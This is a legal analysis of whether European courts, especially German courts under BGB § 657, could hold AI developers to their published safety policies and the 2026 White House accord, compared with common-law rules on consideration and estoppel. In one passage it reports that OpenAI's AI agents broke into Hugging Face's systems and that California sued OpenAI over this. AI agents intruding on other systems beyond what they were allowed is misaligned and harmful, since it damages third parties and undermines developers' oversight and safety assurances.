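# Could a European court hold an AI developer to its published safety policy? Binding unilateral promises in civil-law systems

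## What have AI developers promised, and what could make a promise binding?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, several have published safety policies, which set out the risks a developer will test its models for and what it will do if those risks appear. Developers have also made joint statements, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in September 2026. In this report, a "pledge" is any of these public safety promises, whether a developer makes it alone or with others.

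Nobody pays a developer for a pledge, and the people it would protect do not sign it. In England or the United States, that usually defeats a claim for breach, because common-law courts look for consideration, something the other side gives or promises in exchange. Some legal systems in continental Europe, however, let a declaration bind its maker in certain circumstances, even if nobody has accepted it. Could a European court use that rule to hold a developer to its published safety policy?

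### Safety policies and the Seoul commitments

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of a safety policy in 2023, and the first developer piloted one that September. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a METR survey updated in December 2025, counts twelve published policies: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. At least eight of the twenty companies in the Seoul commitments had therefore not published a policy that METR counted.

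Most policies rely on capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do, or help someone do, that would make it dangerous enough to need new protection. The most common dangers are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reached the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The developer tests its models against the thresholds, typically during training and before and after release, and a result above a threshold triggers safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Others restrict what users can get a released model to do.

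METR sorted the contents of the policies into nine elements. The counts are for December 2025.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
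| Halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that do not understate a model's abilities | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight from inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

The rows on halting deployment and on updating are the most interesting for a lawyer. A condition for halting deployment comes closest to a promise in the everyday sense, because the developer says what it will not do. Eight of the twelve policies combine such a condition with capability thresholds. But all twelve developers also announced that they would revise their policies over time, so each company that made such a promise expects to change it.

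Published safety policies are no longer voluntary everywhere. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. That duty comes from a statute, so it leaves open whether a developer's promise can create a duty where no statute requires the developer to keep it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company signatories were the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explained in *AISN #83* (2026),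 so the accord is not limited to future systems that surpass humans.

The document is short, about a page plus signatures, and most of its wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The companies undertook to put in place four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
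2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees the repairs.

Near the end, the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not they became law. People who run the companies signed this explicit commitment, so a claimant would cite it first in a complaint.

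The circumstances are less helpful to such a claimant. The accord sets no consequences for a breach, as MercoPress reported in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets the companies "define what counts as safety". Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that the companies understood that "they have to self-police", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. People who call a promise morally binding usually mean that it is not legally binding. The phrase is some evidence of how those in the room understood the accord, but it was Trump's and does not settle what the companies took on.

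The accord had no dates at first, but the White House published a timetable after the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is softer. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Even so, the timetable makes part of the accord much easier to judge, because it is simpler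 to establish whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December than whether its controls are "robust".

### Contract, offer and acceptance

Whether these promises could bind a developer depends partly on the kind of legal system in which a claimant sues. In common-law systems, such as those of England, Ireland and the United States, judges built up most of contract law case by case, and the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones. In civil-law systems, such as those of Germany and France, judges start from a code, a single statute with general rules for whole fields of private law. The French Code civil dates from 1804, and the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB) took effect in 1900. The contrast is not absolute, since common-law countries also have many statutes, and German and French judges pay close attention to earlier decisions. In practice, though, a claimant in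 Germany or France has to find a provision of the code, or a settled line of cases under it, that makes the promise binding.

The usual way to make a promise binding is through a contract, which is an agreement that courts will enforce. Lawyers normally divide a contract into an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a proposal definite enough that a simple "yes" completes the deal. Acceptance is that "yes", which a person can give in words or, in many cases, by acting on the offer. The person who makes a promise is the promisor, and the person they owe it to is the promisee.

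Most of continental Europe requires a promise to be accepted before it binds, even when there is nothing to bargain over. Gifts are the clearest example. German and French law both treat a donation as a contract, so the donor owes nothing until the recipient accepts, according to *Promise, Unilateral*, an entry in the 2012 Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law.

A unilateral undertaking (*engagement unilatéral de volonté* in French) is a declaration that binds the person who makes it without anyone accepting it. "Unilateral" refers to the number of people whose will creates the duty, not the number who end up with duties. If Anna promises to give Ben her car and Ben says yes, only Anna has a duty, but it took both of them to create it, so this is a contract. If Anna's promise bound her before Ben replied, it would be a unilateral undertaking.

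Either way, the promisor must intend to be bound, that is, to take on a legal duty. Courts judge this intention mainly by how a reasonable reader would understand the words, not by what the promisor privately had in mind.

A safety policy fits poorly into the contract model of offer and acceptance. A developer that posts one on its website neither asks for nor receives a reply. Most of the people the policy is supposed to protect have never read it, and many will never use the developer's products. If acceptance is necessary, a claim based on the policy is likely to fail however the policy is worded.

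### Why Europe came to require acceptance

The requirement that a promise be accepted is old, though the reasons for it have changed. In the Roman *stipulatio*, the creditor formally asked whether the debtor would give or do something, and the debtor promised to. By asking first, the creditor had in effect accepted the promise in advance, so the *stipulatio* was a contract. Roman law later enforced sales, leases and several other informal agreements based on consent alone, but an informal promise by one person created no obligation.

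One rather marginal exception was the *pollicitatio*, a promise to a town to do something for the public benefit, such as putting up a building, which bound the promisor without acceptance. The jurist Ulpian defined it as the promise of the offeror alone, whereas a pact is an agreement between two people. It is the Roman category that looks most like a safety pledge, since in both cases someone volunteers to do something for the public good. But the Roman promisor had a definite promisee in the town, and a developer that addresses the whole world does not obviously have one.

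The Spanish late scholastics of the sixteenth century were theologians and jurists who worked from Aristotle, Thomas Aquinas and the Roman texts. They treated keeping a promise as a matter of the virtue of fidelity and breaking one as a sin. In the following century, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius started from their work but separated two effects of a promise. In his view, making a promise binds the promisor inwardly, but it gives another person a right only if the promisor transfers the promise to that person, much as an owner hands over a thing. Grotius therefore required an acceptance for an exchange, usually coupled with a promise in return. For acts of generosity, such as gifts, he required special formalities instead.

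Robert Joseph Pothier, the eighteenth-century French jurist whose writings shaped the Code civil, adopted this model of reciprocal promises. In the nineteenth century the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny discarded the idea of a transfer. For Savigny an obligation arose from the union of two wills, and the promises served only to bring the wills together. On that theory a promise standing alone produces no obligation, because there is no second will to unite with the promisor's.

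Lawmakers reached the same result, some before Savigny wrote. The Bavarian code of 1756 and the Prussian code of 1794 stated that a unilateral promise does not bind. The German and Swiss codes, and later the Dutch one, adopted the idea of contract as a meeting of wills.

German law could have made unilateral promises binding more generally. Heinrich Siegel argued in 1873 that they should be a second source of obligations alongside contract. Franz Philipp von Kübel, who drafted the law of obligations for the German Civil Code (BGB), at first planned to make such promises binding without acceptance. He dropped the plan after the drafting commission discussed it, and kept only a few exceptions. One was the publicly announced promise of a reward for performing an act, which became § 657 of the BGB. Philipp Heck was still criticising the restrictive approach in the 1920s.

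In 2012 the position was much as von Kübel had left it. *Promise, Unilateral* reports that European legal systems outside Scotland and some Scandinavian countries did not recognise the unilateral promise as a general basis for an obligation. France rewrote its contract law in 2016, so its rules need a separate look. In most of Europe, anyone who wants to enforce a safety pledge as a promise has to show that the pledge falls within an exception.

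### The sample clause

Real policies run to many pages and no two are alike, which makes them awkward material for testing a legal rule. A simplified pledge is easier to work with. Suppose that a developer publishes this on its website:

> We will not release a model that reaches our High threshold for biological risk until the misuse filters and security controls listed in this policy are in place. We may revise this policy.

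The first sentence is modelled on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, as METR excerpted it in December 2025. OpenAI wrote, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold", and allowed release only once it had "sufficiently minimized" the dangers. The second sentence represents the update provisions that METR found in all twelve policies.

The sample clause is firmer than OpenAI's sentence in two respects. It says "We will not", which refers to future conduct, whereas OpenAI's "We do not" could be read as a description of how the company currently works. The clause also depends on whether listed filters and controls are in place, which an outsider could check, rather than on whether a risk is small enough, which is a matter of judgement, and probably the developer's own. Both differences favour the claimant, so if the sample clause is not binding under a legal doctrine,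 vaguer wording will not be either. Even if the sample clause is binding, many real policies might not be.

Suppose the developer's own tests show that a new model exceeds the threshold, and the company releases it in Europe anyway, with the filters unfinished and the policy unrevised. A user in Berlin or a consumer association in Paris wants a judge to stop the release. Neither paid for the promise or accepted it, and the developer's head office is in California. To win on the promise itself, the claimant needs a rule that makes a public declaration binding without acceptance, and wording that a reasonable reader would take as a legal commitment. The claimant must also be entitled to enforce the promise, and the court must have the power to hear the case. If any of these conditions is not met, the claimant may still have a claim under rules that do not depend on promises, such as the EU's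 ban on misleading commercial practices, which are statements or conduct by a trader that are likely to deceive consumers and affect their decisions.

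## Why would a common-law court usually refuse to enforce such a pledge?

A court in London or San Francisco would probably dismiss a claim based on the sample clause, because nobody gave the developer anything in return for it. A claimant could argue that the policy was an offer to the public, which people accept by doing something, or that others relied on the promise and it would be unjust to let the developer break it. Courts have accepted both arguments for other kinds of promise, but neither fits a safety policy very well.

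### The price of a promise

According to Ungerer's (2023) comparison of the English and German rules, consideration, which is what someone gives in exchange for a promise, can be an act, a return promise, or a decision not to do something. Without consideration, a promise is binding in English law only if the promisor makes it by deed, a document that must meet strict formal requirements. A safety policy published on a developer's website is not a deed, though the developer could put the policy in one.

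What is given in return for a promise can be worth very little. English judges have accepted chocolate wrappers as consideration, because they let the parties decide what a promise is worth. Giving up a freedom can also be enough, as the nineteenth-century authorities quoted in Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcing Promises* show. In Ungerer's view, the doctrine mainly separates enforceable bargains from unenforceable gifts. German law draws much the same line by requiring a notary for promises of gifts.

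Even if "We will not release" in the sample clause counts as a promise, the developer does not ask readers to subscribe, share data or do anything else in return. The user in Berlin may well pay for a subscription, but she is paying for access to the model. If she subscribed before the developer published the policy, her payment also came too early, because English courts do not treat something already given as given in exchange for a later promise.

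A user who subscribed because of the policy has a stronger case, but probably not a strong enough one. The American jurist Samuel Williston imagined a kind man who tells a tramp to walk round the corner to a shop and buy an overcoat on the man's credit. The walk takes some effort, but nobody would think the man wanted it in exchange for the coat, so it is merely a condition of a gift. Williston's rule of thumb, quoted in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, was to ask whether the promisor benefits when the condition is met. A developer does benefit from subscriptions, which helps the user. But the sample clause does not make subscribing a condition, since it promises the same restraint to everyone, whether or not they pay.

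### The smoke ball case

The most famous promise to the public in English law is the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company's advertisement of a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza or a cold after using its influenza remedy, the smoke ball, three times a day for two weeks. The company added that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the ball for about two months, caught influenza and claimed the reward, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co 1893*. She won in the Court of Appeal in December 1892, and the case was reported the following year as *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*.

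The company raised objections that a developer might raise today. It called the advertisement a "mere puff", meaning sales talk that no sensible person would take as a promise. Lord Justice Lindley pointed to the £1,000 deposit, which made sense only if the company meant what it had written. The company also objected that it could not have a contract with the whole world. Lord Justice Bowen replied that it had made an offer to the whole world, but had contracts only with the people who came forward and met the conditions.

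Carlill also did not have to tell the company that she accepted. Bowen observed that someone who advertises a reward for a lost dog does not expect everyone who looks for the dog to write in first. Using the smoke ball was her acceptance. It was also her consideration, because she went to some trouble at the company's request and because people using the product would lead to more sales.

Lawyers call this arrangement a unilateral contract because only one side makes a promise and the other accepts by performing. It differs from a unilateral undertaking, which needs no acceptance. Treating a reward as a contract takes some ingenuity, and Lerner (2004) argued in *Promises of Rewards in a Comparative Perspective* that the civil-law approach, in which the promise binds by itself, gives more coherent results.

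After *Carlill*, a promise can bind a developer even if it was addressed to everybody and no reader wrote back. But the sample clause gives readers nothing to do in return. The smoke ball advertisement set out exactly what people had to do and what they would receive. The only condition in the sample clause is that certain filters and controls are in place, and only the developer can meet it. A court therefore has no act by a reader that it could treat as acceptance or consideration.

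The smoke ball company also argued that it had made only a promise "in honour". Lord Justice A. L. Smith could not see what that meant, unless it was a promise without consideration. On that reasoning, Trump's description of the White House accord as "morally binding" would not by itself defeat a claim. The accord may even have consideration, because each company arguably promised in return for the other companies' promises. But that would most naturally make the six companies promisees of one another, and they have little reason to sue.

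### Relying on a promise

Promissory estoppel stops people from going back on certain promises after others have relied on them, even if there was no consideration. It is much weaker in England than in the United States.

In *Combe v Combe* (1951), the leading English case, a husband promised his wife £100 a year and did not pay. The judges rejected her claim because she had given nothing in return. They held that promissory estoppel was "to be used as a shield and not as a sword". Lord Justice Denning, who had relied on the doctrine a few years earlier in a case about wartime rent, wrote that consideration was still "a cardinal necessity of the formation of a contract".

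Promissory estoppel protects someone whose opponent promised not to insist on an existing right, such as a tenant whose landlord agreed to accept less rent. It does not create a new right, and the promise must be clear and unequivocal, as the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row explained in *Promissory Estoppel (Collatory Case)*. The user in Berlin would need a new right, because she wants a judge to stop a release.

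Fifty years later, the clothing supplier Baird Textile tried to change the rule. It claimed £53.6 million from Marks & Spencer, arguing that the retailer had led it to expect a long-term relationship, with orders in reasonable quantities and at reasonable prices. Baird asked the Court of Appeal to follow Australia, where the High Court had allowed a claim based on estoppel alone. The court refused in a 2001 judgment, published by the legal database BAILII. It considered itself bound by earlier decisions, including *Combe*, and found the supposed obligation too uncertain because there was no objective way to work out what quantity or price was reasonable.

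American courts are more generous. Many of them follow section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law that is not itself a statute. Under section 90, a promise binds without consideration if:

- the promisor should reasonably have expected it to make the promisee, or someone else, act or hold back from acting;
- it did have that effect; and
- enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice.

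Even then, the court can limit the remedy. In one illustration in the Restatement, a distributor wrongly tells a man that he has a franchise, and the man spends $1,150 preparing to sell radios. He gets the $1,150 back, but not the profit he would have made on the radios.

Under the official comments, judges should consider whether the reliance was reasonable, definite and substantial, and how formally the promisor made the promise. The user in Berlin has to show that she did something, or gave something up, because of the safety policy; feeling reassured by it is not enough. Section 90 waives proof of reliance for charitable subscriptions, which are promises to give to a charity. A safety pledge may be for the public good, but it promises nothing to a charity, so that exception is unlikely to help her.

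Vague wording is a problem for claims in both contract and estoppel. If a developer writes that it takes safety seriously, a judge can dismiss the sentence as a puff. OpenAI's condition that it has "sufficiently minimized" the dangers is more specific, but it is open to the objection that defeated Baird, because a court would have to decide how much is sufficient. The sample clause largely avoids this problem because it refers to listed filters and controls.

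American courts can sometimes enforce even a general promise when the promisor's conduct makes it more definite. In *Harvey v. Dow*, reproduced in the same Open Casebook chapter, a couple had often told their children that they would one day have some of the family land. Their daughter spent about $200,000 building a house there, and her father agreed to the site and did much of the carpentry. The trial judge ruled that the parents' promises were too indefinite to enforce. In 2008 Maine's highest court set aside that judgment and sent the case back because the judge had considered the parents' general statements but not their conduct.

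### The best case for a claimant

These cases leave a little room for a claim, and the most plausible claimant is probably a business customer. For example, a company that makes hospital software might choose the developer over a cheaper rival because of the sample clause, then spend a year building its product on the developer's models. If the developer then broke the pledge and the hospitals objected to it as a supplier, the company would have to start again with another developer's models.

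In England, this company would rely on *Carlill* and on *Bowerman and Another v Association of British Travel Agents Ltd* (1995). ABTA, a trade association, had a notice displayed in travel businesses describing how it protected customers if a member failed financially. The Court of Appeal held that the notice was an offer and created a contract between ABTA and the customer. According to the law report in The Independent, an ordinary member of the public would have understood ABTA to be taking on a legal commitment. A year earlier, New Zealand's Court of Appeal had found a unilateral contract in the education ministry's statements that people who completed a teaching course would get jobs.

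The software company would argue that developers publish safety policies partly to win customers, just as ABTA advertised its scheme to reassure people about booking with its members. By choosing the developer, the company did what the policy encouraged it to do. *Carlill* also helps the company's argument, because the judges counted an indirect boost to sales as a benefit to the promisor.

I think the developer's argument is stronger. ABTA promised to protect the customers who booked, and the New Zealand ministry promised jobs to the people who trained. Each promise offered a particular group something in return for acting in a particular way. The sample clause is about how the developer will treat its own models, whoever buys them.

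The developer could also cite a case about the word "policy". A mining company told a bank in a letter that its policy was to ensure that a subsidiary could meet its debts to the bank. The subsidiary defaulted, and the bank sued. The Court of Appeal held that the letter stated a present fact and made no promise about the future, according to isurv's *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation*. But the mining company had refused to give the bank a guarantee, and both sides knew what such a "comfort letter" meant, according to the extract from the judgment in *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Malaysia Mining Corporation*. The precedent is weaker than it looks because readers of a safety policy have no such history with the developer, and "we will not" refers to the future.

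The company has a better chance under section 90, because it spent money and the developer could have foreseen that business customers would read the policy. Section 90 also covers promises not to do something. In another of the Restatement's illustrations, someone buys a house on a hill after a neighbour promises not to build where it would block the view, and a court will hold the neighbour to that promise.

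But the house buyer asked for the promise and got it personally, from a neighbour who did not reserve the right to change it. The sample clause ends with "We may revise this policy", so the developer would argue that nobody could reasonably spend a year's budget on the assumption that it would stay the same. The company could fairly answer that the developer broke the policy without first revising it, and that might persuade some judges. Even then, the court would probably award compensation for wasted spending, which would not keep the model off the market. The user in Berlin would get no compensation, having spent no money in reliance on the pledge.

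### Do people feel more bound by an exchange?

One possible defence of consideration is that people may take a promise more seriously when they get something for it. Engel and Schmelzer (2017), in *Committing the English and the Continental Way*, tested this idea in a laboratory in Bonn with 180 participants, mostly students but excluding law students.

In each pair of participants, one player would receive 1,200 tokens, worth €12, and could give any of them to the other. The experimenters doubled whatever that player gave. Before anyone knew who would get the tokens, both players promised how much they would give. Each then decided how much to give if chosen. Nothing forced them to keep their word. The experiment compared three versions of this game.

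| Version | Participants | What players knew about each other's promises | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental | 66 | Neither saw the other's promise | 71% |
| Common I | 66 | Each saw the other's promise before deciding what to give | 68% |
| Common II | 48 | As in Common I, but each had also made a promise that depended on the other's | 65% |

Players in Common II kept their promises slightly less often than the other players, though the differences were not statistically significant. If an exchange made people feel more bound, they should have kept their promises most often. They expected others to promise more, but their own behavior was more cautious after adjustment for those expectations.

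The result is modest evidence against the idea that people need an exchange to feel bound. The study was large enough to detect a moderate difference reliably, but could have missed a small one. All the participants were in Germany, where the law may have shaped their intuitions. The "Continental" version is also an odd model of a public pledge, because the other player never saw the promise. Students deciding what to do with €12 may not behave like a company deciding whether to delay a profitable product.

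### What American plaintiffs argued instead

In November 2026, two groups of plaintiffs sued frontier developers in San Francisco, and neither claimed breach of a promise. Four nonprofits filed first, on 12 November, as Public Citizen announced in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). They asked for a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*.

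Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta is relying on public nuisance law and on the same statute as the nonprofits, the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of that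 statute, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These claims do not depend on whether anyone gave OpenAI something in return for its assurances.

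## Does the German public promise of reward cover a safety policy?

The user in Berlin has a better starting point in German law, where a promise can be binding without consideration. Since a reform in 2001, the official heading of § 657 BGB, the exception for public promises of reward, has been "Binding promise" (*Bindendes Versprechen*). This heading is much broader than the provision itself, and *Preisausschreiben* (Bromme 2024), a doctoral thesis on prize competitions, suggests replacing it with one that mentions the reward.

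### A bug bounty and the sample clause

Under § 657, anyone who publicly announces a reward for performing an act, in particular for bringing about a result, must pay it to the person who performs the act. German lawyers call this an *Auslobung*. The usual textbook example is a reward for finding a lost pet, and police forces also use rewards to find witnesses. An *Auslobung* suits people who want something done but do not know who can do it. Bromme explains that the announcement serves the economic function of a broker.

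An AI developer can make such a promise by setting up a bug bounty, which pays people who find and report flaws in a company's software. Suppose that the developer that published the sample clause also posts this:

> We will pay €20,000 to the first person who reports a flaw that lets users get round the misuse filters listed in our safety policy.

The wording and the sum are invented, like the sample clause. Both announcements are on the same website and concern the same filters, but only one fits § 657.

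| Element of § 657 | Bug bounty | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | €20,000 | None |
| Act by someone else | Reporting a flaw | None |
| Person entitled | The first to report a flaw, even without knowing of the bounty | Nobody in particular |

Džipković (2024) writes in *Comparative View of Public Promise of Reward* that the announcement has to address people whom the promisor cannot identify individually. It can address a group such as the members of a profession, and it can be a public social media post. A page on the developer's website easily meets this requirement.

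The first problem with the sample clause is that it offers no reward. An announcement must specify the reward, so a promise of "a valuable reward" for finding a wallet is not binding. The reward can be something other than money, but Bromme writes that it must leave the recipient better off economically. If storing the promised object would cost far more than the object is worth, the promise may fail for lack of a reward. The developer's restraint may make everyone in Berlin a little safer, but it does not reward a particular person for doing something.

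The second problem is that a promise of reward must be for an act, such as the researcher's report of a flaw that earns the €20,000, and the sample clause doesn't ask readers to do anything. The comparison with *Carlill* failed for the same reason.

§ 657 is attractive to a claimant because the person who performs the act does not have to know about the promise. A researcher who reports a flaw out of public spirit and hears of the bounty a week later can still claim the money. Džipković would even allow a claim by someone who reported the flaw before the developer announced the bounty. English law is stricter, because nobody can accept an offer they have never heard of. Few people read safety policies, so the German rule could help claimants, but § 657 still requires someone to have performed the act that the promise rewards.

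Heinrich Siegel, the nineteenth-century advocate of unilateral promises, distinguished two duties that help to explain how the bounty works. The first is to stand by one's word, which a promisor can owe before anyone knows who will benefit. The second is to deliver what one promised, which requires a definite creditor. On this view, the developer is bound by the bounty from the day it appears, but owes €20,000 only once someone reports a flaw. A safety pledge most resembles the first duty, which has very little force under § 657 without the second.

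The drafters of the BGB deliberately chose to treat a promise of reward as a binding unilateral promise, and the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, follows that theory. A few German scholars still prefer to treat it as a contract.

Some real bounties might also fall outside § 657. If a company promises only to consider paying for useful reports, it has not promised a reward. Bromme makes the same distinction for orchestra auditions and scholarship programmes, which look like competitions but usually leave the organiser free to choose nobody. If a jury will choose the best report, the bounty is a prize competition under § 661. The company must then set a deadline for entries, and the jury's decision binds everyone who took part.

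### Changing one's mind

Under § 658, the promisor can withdraw the reward until someone has performed the act. The withdrawal is valid only if the promisor publishes it in the same way as the original promise or notifies people individually. A researcher who has spent three months looking for a flaw gets nothing if the developer properly withdraws the bounty the day before the report arrives. According to Džipković, the developer does not have to cover the researcher's expenses either, because such a duty would restrict its right to withdraw.

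The promisor can give up the right to revoke the promise by saying so in the announcement. If there is any doubt, setting a deadline for the act counts as giving up that right. A developer that offers €20,000 for flaws reported by 30 June would normally have to keep the offer open until then.

The sample clause ends with "We may revise this policy", but in German law the power to change a promise does not by itself make it worthless. A promise of a reward is binding under § 657 even though the promisor can usually withdraw it. The developer in the example released its model without revising the policy. If § 657 covered the sample clause, the developer could not treat the release itself as a withdrawal, because it had not announced one.

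Even so, § 658 would give the user at most advance notice. The developer could publish a weaker policy and release the model later the same day. Nobody would have ended its right to withdraw the earlier promise by performing a requested act, because the clause does not request any act.

### Letters about prizes

§ 661a deals with a different kind of promise. Some traders send letters that give consumers the impression they have won a prize, when the traders don't intend to hand one over. The section lets the consumer demand the prize. The EU's Court of Justice has also heard disputes about such letters, in which it had to decide where consumers could sue.

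This looks closer to a broken safety pledge than a reward for finding a lost dog does. A business makes an impressive statement to consumers and does not honour it, and a court enforces it. The consumer does not have to perform any act, and the trader's private intentions are no defence.

But the Federal Court of Justice and most scholars regard the duty under § 661a as coming from the statute, not from the trader's promise. The sample clause does not tell any consumer that they have won something, and a developer does not send it to people individually. § 661a shows that German law can hold a company to its words, but the legislature did this by passing a specific rule against a particular abuse.

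### Why § 657 is an exception

Under § 311(1) BGB, creating an obligation by a legal transaction requires a contract between the parties unless a statute provides otherwise. Bromme concludes that the law of obligations has a closed list of exceptions, consisting of the public promise of reward and its subtype, the prize competition. People can also make a will or set up a foundation by declaration alone, but other parts of the code govern these. The code's drafters intended another exception for bearer bonds, which entitle the holder to payment, but most scholars now require a contract there too, so the list has become shorter since 1900.

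Von Kübel, the drafter who had wanted the opposite rule, argued in 1877 that commerce needed binding unilateral promises and that respect for the promisor's free will supported them. He saw no reason why a promise should depend on another person's will.

The first draft of the BGB explicitly rejected this idea in § 342, which stated that a unilateral promise was not binding without acceptance unless a statute provided otherwise. The drafters had already allowed for promises of reward, foundations and bearer bonds, and they added § 342 to prevent anyone from deriving a general principle from those three exceptions.

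The final code replaced § 342 with the contract requirement that is now in § 311(1). A claimant could correctly point out that the code no longer declares unilateral promises to be without effect. But this probably would not help, because someone who needs a contract and does not have one still has no claim.

Defenders of the acceptance requirement give two main reasons for it. The first is that acceptance helps to distinguish a binding promise from a mere statement of intent, and the second is that people should not have rights forced on them. Philipp Heck, who criticized the requirement in the 1920s, called it an anachronism and thought that nobody had an interest in being protected from such a gift. His reply to the second reason is convincing for a safety pledge, since few people would object to having a right that a dangerous model stay off the market. The first reason is harder to dismiss,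 because a company that writes about its future conduct on a website may be making a promise or describing a plan, and there is no reply from a reader to help show which.

### Could a court stretch § 657?

A claimant could argue that, under the sample clause, using the developer's models is the act and protection from biological risk is the reward. This fails because the clause promises the same restraint to everyone, customer or not. The argument that a subscription is consideration fails for the same reason.

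Different wording would help a little. Suppose the developer wrote, "If anyone shows that a model exceeds our High threshold, we will withhold it until the filters are in place." The policy would then specify an act for an outsider to perform and a consequence if they do. But it is unclear whether withholding a model can be a reward. Scholars disagree on whether a reward must have monetary value. Džipković thinks it must, because otherwise it would not interest the public, while Bromme observes that winners of competitions often care about the prestige. Unlike prestige, which goes to the winner, a decision to withhold a model benefits the researcher no more than anyone else.

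If the developer added a payment of €1,000 to this sentence, the researcher would have a good claim to the money. The researcher would not necessarily be able to enforce the pause as well, because the money would be the reward and the pause would still be something the developer had said it would do.

The most serious attempt to extend the promise of reward to a safety policy relies on analogy. German courts can apply a provision to a case outside its wording if the code has an unintended gap and the interests at stake are comparable. For example, § 661(4) lets the organiser of a prize competition demand ownership of an entry if the announcement provided for this. The drafters were thinking of physical objects, such as architects' models, and did not deal with copyright in a play or a design. Bromme therefore joins the general view that § 661(4) applies by analogy to intellectual property.

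A safety pledge fails the first part of this test because the drafters considered von Kübel's proposal to enforce unilateral promises that offer no reward, and chose to require a contract instead. The second part is also hard to meet, because § 657 protects a person who has done what the promisor wanted and would otherwise go unpaid. The user in Berlin has a real interest in the developer's restraint, but she has done nothing for which the developer owes her.

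A constitutional argument is also possible, because Germany's Basic Law protects private autonomy, the freedom of individuals to arrange their own legal affairs. In Bromme's view, this includes the freedom to take on duties by one's own declaration, and the constitution requires other people's consent only where the declaration would interfere with their rights. On that view, a pledge that gives the public a right and imposes nothing on it would not need the public's consent.

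This argument is awkward for a claimant, however, because the freedom belongs to the person who wants to be bound, and a developer fighting a lawsuit does not want to be. Bromme also thinks that promises of reward and prize competitions leave enough room for this freedom, so the constitution does not require the legislature to recognise other binding unilateral promises.

### Treating the policy as an offer

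If § 657 does not apply, the user needs a contract. She could argue that the developer made an offer to the public and that she accepted it without replying. Under § 151 BGB, a contract can form without notice of acceptance if common practice makes such notice unnecessary or the person making the offer has waived it. A developer that publishes a policy on a website plainly does not expect each user to notify it of acceptance.

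§ 151 lets a user accept without notifying the developer, but she must still decide to take up the offer and behave in a way that shows this. If she read the policy and then opened an account, she has some evidence that she accepted. Because the offer would bring her only advantages, she could argue that very little conduct should be enough. Someone who had never heard of the policy could not have accepted it, so this route lacks the main attraction of § 657.

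She also has to show that there was an offer, meaning that the developer expressed an intention to make a contract with every reader who wanted one and to give each of them a right to stop a release. A reasonable reader might doubt that any company meant to do that unless it said so more clearly.

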